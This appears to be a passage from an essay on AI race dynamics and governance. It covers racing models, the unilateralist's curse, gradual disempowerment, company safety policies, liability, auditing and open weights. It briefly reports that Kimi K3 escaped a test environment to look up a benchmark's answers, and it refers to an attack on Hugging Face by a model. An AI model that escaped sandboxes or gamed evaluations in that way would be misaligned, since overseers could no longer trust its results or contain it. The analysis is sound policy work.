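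Once teams know their own capabilities, learning each other's can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Secrecy is safer when the teams are bitter rivals and their capabilities vary widely. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are even weaker. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader drops its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. However, openness is safer when the enmity is milder and the range of capability is narrow. Anyone deciding whether companies should disclose more or less about their progress would need to know which kind of race those companies are in.

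Extra teams usually increase the danger. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each is less likely to win as the field grows. Each team therefore has less reason to worry about the disaster it might cause by winning, while cutting safety gives it the same advantage as before. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging from 0 to 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. In this comparison, however, extra teams help only once the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent.

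Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and they encourage teams to merge. Their model assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe if it takes enough time, so a single team, with no reason to cut corners, would choose complete safety. Konwinski's case for openness starts from the opposite assumption, that builders make mistakes they can't see. The model shows how rivalry could make a team ignore dangers it knows about, but it doesn't show whether a team without rivals would discover dangers it had missed.

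### Races with different rules

In the 2013 model, any lead, however small, guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The 2013 model therefore describes one of the more dangerous kinds of race, and a market in which the second-best company still makes a good profit should be somewhat safer than the model's figures imply.

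They also found that information about rivals has opposite effects depending on how close the race is. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are nearly level have more reason to cut safety, at least by the reasoning of the 2013 model.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when regulation would help by comparing the behaviour that would be best for society with the behaviour that spreads when developers imitate whoever is doing well. If the race can be won quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to do better than their rivals while leaving everyone else worse off, so there is a case for regulation. But private and public interests conflict only for certain combinations of risk and timing, so applying the same rules everywhere may not help. In a long race, society can even be better off under some conditions if developers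 take more risks, because excessive caution delays the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues left this out, since delay does no harm in their model unless a rival finishes first.

A narrower lead is always more dangerous in the 2013 model, but not always in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models states that might deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. But between highly hostile rivals, the danger they share can fall when a state that is already close draws level. Safer technology may also help less than hoped, since states can respond by taking more risks.

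*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When being first is very valuable, though, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. An agreement might therefore be possible only for a limited time, even if nobody's intentions change.

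None of these models measures how dangerous the actual AI race is. Enmity, the value of winning and what developers give up by taking precautions are all assumptions. Nobody has measured how much OpenAI or the Chinese government would mind a rival succeeding safely. A race between two states also needs separate treatment, because a state may fear conquest as well as lost profits.

How much precautions set a developer back seems especially uncertain. The 2013 model subtracts every precaution from a team's score, but some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell. Zuckerberg relies on this when he says that people won't trust an agent that works against them. Where he is right, safety adds to a developer's score and competition rewards it. The race to the bottom concerns the other precautions, those that take time or money and that customers can't see, such as a long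 delay to look for hidden misalignment. Companies' behavior in such cases is better evidence of how large this group is than any of the equations.

### One optimist is enough

Developers can also do harm without racing or acting selfishly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but each relies on their own judgement, which may be wrong. If the act is harmful, it still happens as soon as one of them wrongly thinks it worthwhile.

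Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent, this chance is 14 per cent for three actors and 40 per cent for ten. The risk grows with the number of actors, even if each is equally careful, because the most optimistic one can act alone and expose everyone to the harm.

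This assumes that developers make independent mistakes, but AI companies copy each other, so they will share some errors. If they shared every error, the chance that at least one of ten developers acts would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer. If half of each developer's 5 per cent chance came from a flaw that misled all of them at once, the chance that at least one acts would be about 10 per cent for three developers and 25 per cent for ten.

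Shared errors probably mean that adding another company increases the danger by less than the simple formula suggests, but they also make a vote among developers a weaker safeguard. If three developers make independent mistakes, a majority wrongly approves the act less than 1 per cent of the time. This rises to nearly 3 per cent with the half-shared errors and 5 per cent with fully shared errors, which is no better than relying on one developer.

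Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can pool their evidence before deciding. If they can't, each can estimate the value of the act on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, which makes a sensible person more cautious as the group grows. They can also defer to a law, an institution or a vote while continuing to disagree. In 1974, American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, so that they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research. But the microbiologists could identify each other and wanted an agreement, whereas AI developers are also competing for money.

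Vetoes also make mistakes more likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose a beneficial agreement needs ten signatures, and each party has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The agreement will fail 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five states can block a resolution, as a real example. A rule that let any one government veto a new AI system would therefore replace too many launches with too few, the kind of mistake Hanson worries about.

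Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to the same documents would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did some good. They also suggest counting the votes of everyone affected by a decision, which might have vindicated Ellsberg. If the public could vote on releasing a dangerous AI model, the optimists inside the industry would have much less influence.

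### Inventions that nobody can take back

The more damage one person can do, the more a single misjudgement matters. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, but Bostrom thinks this was due to luck rather than care. If someone did draw one, it could not be uninvented.

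Nuclear weapons illustrate his point. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but students barred from the subject would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Sooner or later somebody would have used such a bomb, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

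Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

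Cheap weapons are only one way this could happen. A technology might give states an advantage if they strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. It might also cause an unforeseen accident. Bostrom includes a race for superintelligence among the cases where incentives are the problem. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor, as the leader does in the 2013 model.

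He looks for remedies that would work against most black balls. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and, he thinks, a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against a weapon that a single person could use, because halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would still leave some. He favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, much as Buterin does, but says this isn't enough where destruction stays easier than defence, which leaves surveillance and global governance as the remaining options.

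In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Watching individuals doesn't restrain states, however, so the world would also need an authority that could force governments to keep dangerous technologies under control. Under the hypothesis, that authority could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will.

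Bostrom lists objections to building this surveillance system and doesn't say that anyone should. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down eccentrics. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also argues that nobody could build such a system in the few days between the discovery of a cheap weapon and the first attack, and that a carefully designed one might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone could use it.

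This supports more central control only in proportion to the chance that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom calls that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warned about relying too much on governance. A permanent tyranny would be about as hard to undo as a black ball, so the choice also depends on which is more likely, and there is very little evidence about that.

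The hypothesis also supports much narrower measures than the Panopticon. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that people don't own the machines that make it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want similar screening. The Panopticon would be an odd defence against misalignment, because it monitors people through tags they wear, and a misaligned AI wouldn't wear one. It would also depend on AI systems to interpret what everyone on Earth was doing.

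### Losing influence without a takeover

The dangers discussed so far are disasters that would happen at an identifiable time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could leave humanity powerless without an accident, an attack or an AI that seizes control. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but these systems also depend on human labour and thought.
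2. That dependence is easy to overlook, because no society has ever done without it.
3. As AI improves, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that don't, and states will face the same pressure from other states.
4. Once the economy and the government can run without people, they have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to object.
5. Each loss makes others more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, for example, and the resulting laws make them richer.

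Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues take this as a sign of how closely the economy is tied to people, who produce and buy most of its output. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink towards nothing, and most households' spending would shrink with them unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

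For states, they point to countries that live mainly on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, whereas a state with AI soldiers and police wouldn't have to worry that they might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

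The milder outcome could look like success, because people might grow richer and public services might improve even as a shrinking share of the world's resources went to anything humans wanted. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked, so better alignment of individual systems wouldn't be enough. It is also hard for one institution to make up for the failure of another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, for example, it gains economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

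Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the humans who own the companies and machines. These owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax the AIs' earnings. If alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could also warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies, a group small enough to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

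This argument seems right about who would lose first but is less convincing about those at the top, because owning something on paper isn't the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority still works in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. However, English kings didn't drift out of power quietly. Parliament had to fight for it, and one king was executed. Property and taxation also depend on a state to enforce them, and the question is whether states would keep serving people.

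Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since humans can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. Because the process would be slow, people could respond to problems as they appeared, with much better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about waiting, because the same process would weaken people's ability to respond. Unions would lose their leverage, protest would become easier to suppress, and companies would have more money to oppose new rules.

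Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies resist sliding towards ruin. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that slows things down, such as political movements, backlash and open conflict. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". It is fair to object that Kulveit and colleagues describe too smooth a decline, though they do discuss resistance and give reasons to expect that it will weaken. Conflict also needn't protect anyone, since fear might lead the public to demand restraint but might also lead a government to hand more of its army to AI.

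The danger from competition depends a good deal on whether people who can see the trap could agree to avoid it. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors suggested, with some uncertainty, that even AI representatives perfectly loyal to their owners might not solve such problems. The example was a group of local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make threats they could not take back, or refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would weaken their side later. If agreement gets easier as everyone gets smarter, better AI could reduce the danger from competition, but if it gets harder, people would need to settle the important limits while humans still do most of the bargaining.

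## Do AI companies compete on safety, and could the law make them?

Competition can also push companies to be more careful, if customers and staff prefer careful companies. Amodei thinks this has already happened in AI. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, he describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through recruitment. Some people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this "somewhat like Adam Smith's invisible hand", since the pressure comes from many people deciding separately.

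He admits that the strategy involves a tradeoff, because a company that stays ahead has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. If rivals adopted all of Anthropic's safeguards but reached dangerous capabilities a year earlier because they were chasing it, the world might be worse off. Counting the practices that rivals copied therefore can't show whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall, and nobody knows how the industry would have developed without it.

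The narrower claim, that safer practice spreads between rivals, is easier to check. Evidence would support it if companies adopted a practice soon after a rival did, before any law required it, and kept it even when it slowed them down or lost them sales. The last condition matters most because cheap or popular safeguards would spread even in a race to the bottom. If companies copied only those, or dropped expensive safeguards because rivals hadn't followed, that would count against Amodei's claim. His story about recruits is relevant evidence, but he has an interest in believing it, and he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X".

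### What rivals copied

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, listing levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need before going beyond each one. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons requests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies.

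The timing fits Amodei's theory, because no law yet required these documents. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had proposed the idea before Anthropic tried it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR's proposal. So OpenAI might have written a framework without pressure from Anthropic. More recent frameworks are even weaker evidence, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them.

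Those laws may have resulted from the voluntary policies, as Anthropic believes. If so, setting an example has worked partly by showing legislators what companies can manage, and the resulting laws also affect companies that don't care about their reputation.

The safeguards that spread were fairly affordable. Anthropic says it introduced its protections against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same for more capable models. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

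### What companies will do if a rival is less careful

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The three leading developers have since changed their policies to take their rivals' behaviour into account, in different ways.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework.

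Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company considers rivals' models when judging whether its own is safe enough to release. If other public models are as capable and have few safeguards against misuse, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it normally recommends, if that security at least matches that of similar models. The previous version, from September 2025, already made the broader point that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them.

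Google DeepMind's reasoning is correct for any single release, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack gains little from a fourth unguarded model when three are available. However, when several companies reason this way about each other, each release makes the next one look harmless. All four might be much safer if they held back together, but none of them can achieve that alone.

Anthropic changed its policy the most. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Version 3.4, which took effect in July, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or that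 double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

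The third commitment puts a race to the top in writing, with a limit on cost. None of the commitments requires Anthropic to wait in a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in the 2013 racing model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve, and Anthropic must compare its safeguards with those of its rivals in its risk report.

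Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also cited the lack of clear test results on whether models had crossed its thresholds, and the US government's turn towards competitiveness and growth.

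How bad this was depends on how firm the old pledge was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, adds that earlier versions had always let the company withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers nonetheless think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. The timing seems to me the most telling detail. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it paused while others pressed on, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of what competition might do.

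### Models that companies held back

However, companies have made real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Much other research on Astra and on hacking had to wait for tougher security.

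Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. This is rare evidence of the burden of safety precautions, which researchers who model AI races have to assume. OpenAI accepted this overhead, so it is not giving up everything for speed.

It is less clear that competition on safety produced this restraint. The changes came soon after the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI said they were part of a broader tightening. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists less flattering explanations for the industry's caution that month: companies might want to shut out smaller rivals, control their spending before going public, or be short of computing power. Some of the restraint also came from government. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more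 heavily safeguarded successor to Mythos, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### What the grades suggest

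The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out OpenAI's pause. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators and graded against an absolute standard. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

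| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
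| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The industry as a whole did worst on "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy, research and internal controls for AI that could threaten humanity.

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta rose, while four fell. This suggests that reputation isn't pulling the industry upwards, since the companies at the bottom should then be catching up. Meta improved after publishing a fuller safety framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the law may explain its rise better than competition does. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own.

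The letter grades deserve less trust than the ranking. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Since the previous edition, the institute has also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct hadn't worsened. But these choices seem unlikely to hide a strong race to the top among nine companies.

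The evidence fits a limited version of Amodei's theory. Companies copy safeguards that cost little or that customers and officials come to value, and they sometimes adopt more expensive ones after a scare. But the most expensive promise is to stop while others continue, and companies increasingly make it conditional on what their rivals do. Amodei says that a competitive race to the bottom is "very real", and he now wants legislation.

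### Making developers pay for harm

One way to change what competition rewards is to make developers pay for the damage their models do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and that its developer can reduce this chance by spending on precautions. The last two columns of the table add the cost of precautions to the damages the developer should expect to pay.

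| Spent on precautions | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's cost if it pays for all harm | Developer's cost if it pays for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000m | $1,000m | $200m |
| $100m | 4% | $400m | $500m | $180m |
| $300m | 1% | $100m | $400m | $320m |
| $500m | 0.5% | $50m | $550m | $510m |

A developer that pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes does best by spending $100 million on safety, which leaves a 4 per cent chance of disaster. Spending another $200 million would prevent $300 million of expected harm, but would save the developer only $60 million in expected damages. If courts make it pay for all the harm, it will spend $300 million, which is also the best choice for society.

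This approach is appealing because no official has to know which precautions work. The developer uses its own knowledge to choose them, as Hayek would want, and a rival that takes fewer precautions faces larger expected damages. Much depends on the legal rule, though. Under a negligence rule, victims have to show what a careful developer would have done, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Under strict liability, they need only show that the model caused the harm.

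It can be hard to prove that an AI model caused harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. Those cases have a known victim and often a record of the conversation, but after a cyberattack, investigators may not know which model the attackers used, or whether they needed it. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to burdening companies for what others do with their products also applies here, though it is weaker when a model attacks someone without being directed to.

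### Harm too large to pay for

Liability breaks down when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose the chances in the table stay the same, but a disaster would cost $500 billion and the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. It therefore chooses its precautions to minimise

spending + chance of disaster × min(harm, what it can pay).

The developer's costs have not changed, so it still spends $300 million and accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Spending another $200 million would now prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, but would save the developer only $50 million. Even with a perfect court system, the developer treats a $500 billion disaster as a $10 billion one. In the worst cases, such as human extinction, there would be no court and nobody to sue.

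Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out. A developer that spent $300 million on precautions would pay a premium of $1 billion, and one that spent $500 million would pay a premium of $500 million. The developer would spend the extra $200 million because it would save $500 million a year in premiums. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work, and a developer that nobody would insure couldn't launch.

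But this works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If everyone pays the same premium, insurance makes things worse, because the developer's own money is no longer at stake. Insurers usually set prices using many past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. A flaw that companies have copied from each other could also lead to claims against all of them at once. A $100 billion policy would still leave four-fifths of the harm in this example uncovered. Rich companies could also afford large premiums more easily, which would worry anyone who wants many developers.

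Governments could instead penalise dangerous behaviour before it causes a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face probably did far less damage than a similar attack by a more capable model would. If courts awarded compensation only for the actual damage, developers would have little reason to prevent a more harmful attack. A fine based on what might have happened would give them a stronger reason, but someone would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was, and developers would have an incentive to hide near misses.

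### Private auditors and an industry standards body

Insurers, courts and regulators need someone who can judge whether a developer has been careful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties for models above a set threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a release, but the law would limit this power to those four risks to guard against political favouritism.

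The testers could belong to an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Or they could be private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". Competing auditors might find better tests than a single agency, and could hire more quickly. Amodei accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and says that Anthropic favoured only transparency laws at first because rules written then might have missed the real dangers.

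A company may prefer a lenient private auditor. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could switch to another agency. A government could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund, and withdraw the licence of any that missed obvious dangers.

Anthropic's voluntary system has some of these protections. Anthropic will not use reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose income depends entirely on companies like it. However, it selects the reviewers itself, subject to approval by its trust. Its policy requires outside review only when the public risk report for a highly capable model leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. Anthropic admits that there are no well-established organisations to do these reviews.

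Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above them counts as frontier, whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from. Less capable models are exempt.
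2. Developers voluntarily hand over frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. The body writes its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them, and updates them perhaps every quarter.
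5. If the danger becomes serious enough, it can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The third step matters most for competition. While testing is voluntary, a company that delays a release to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. Once every frontier model has to pass, a company can't gain by skipping the tests. Hassabis also expects prestige to help, since only the most capable developers would count as "Frontier Labs".

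Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both praised the proposal, which would regulate their companies, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

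Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal, which would start as voluntary, with Amodei's stronger proposal for a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. The case for starting voluntarily is that nobody yet knows which tests work, and a bad compulsory test could hold back safe models while letting dangerous ones through. The case against is that companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary commitments when they are expensive. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, or by when.

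Industry would probably provide most of the money for the body Hassabis proposes, and at first the body would consult developers about the tests. Both arrangements make sense because the body needs expensive computing power and expertise that few outsiders have. They also give the largest companies a chance to shape rules that their smaller competitors will have to follow. Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but the supervising government agency would have to be willing to overrule the companies.

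Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. An inspector who received OpenAI's model 30 days before launch would have started work after the attack on Hugging Face. To catch such behaviour early, inspectors would need access while a company is still training its models and using them internally. Anthropic has begun to allow this by working with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's.

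## Should the most capable models be free to download?

If inspectors miss a flaw in a closed model, its developer can still retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this to the copies other people hold. Supporters of open release accept this loss of control because it also stops any company or government from taking the model away from people who rely on it. How much the loss matters depends on what the model lets people do that they couldn't do before.

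### What publishing the weights changes

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patients' records on site and adapt the model to its own paperwork. It pays only for computing power, and no supplier can alter or retire the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these benefits and adds that some safety research, including the institute's own, needs access to the weights.

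Open models also reach people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on their phones.

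A model can be free to download without being fully open. Mozilla, which strongly favours open AI, looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore test the finished model but can't see what it learned from. Licences can also carry conditions. TechInformed explains that companies may use Moonshot's Kimi K3 internally without restriction, but some businesses selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

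Few people can run the largest models at home. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Most users have to rent the hardware, though they can choose the provider. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, smaller models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

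A developer gives up control of a model by making it free to download. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publication ends these options permanently. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

This affects misalignment as well as misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train a better-behaved successor, but it can't make anyone stop using K3.

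### Harm compared with what?

An open model that explains how to write a scam email does little harm if people can find the same advice with a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, breaks their test into six steps.

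1. Say who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Work out how much of that harm would happen without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Look for evidence of how much harm publishing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

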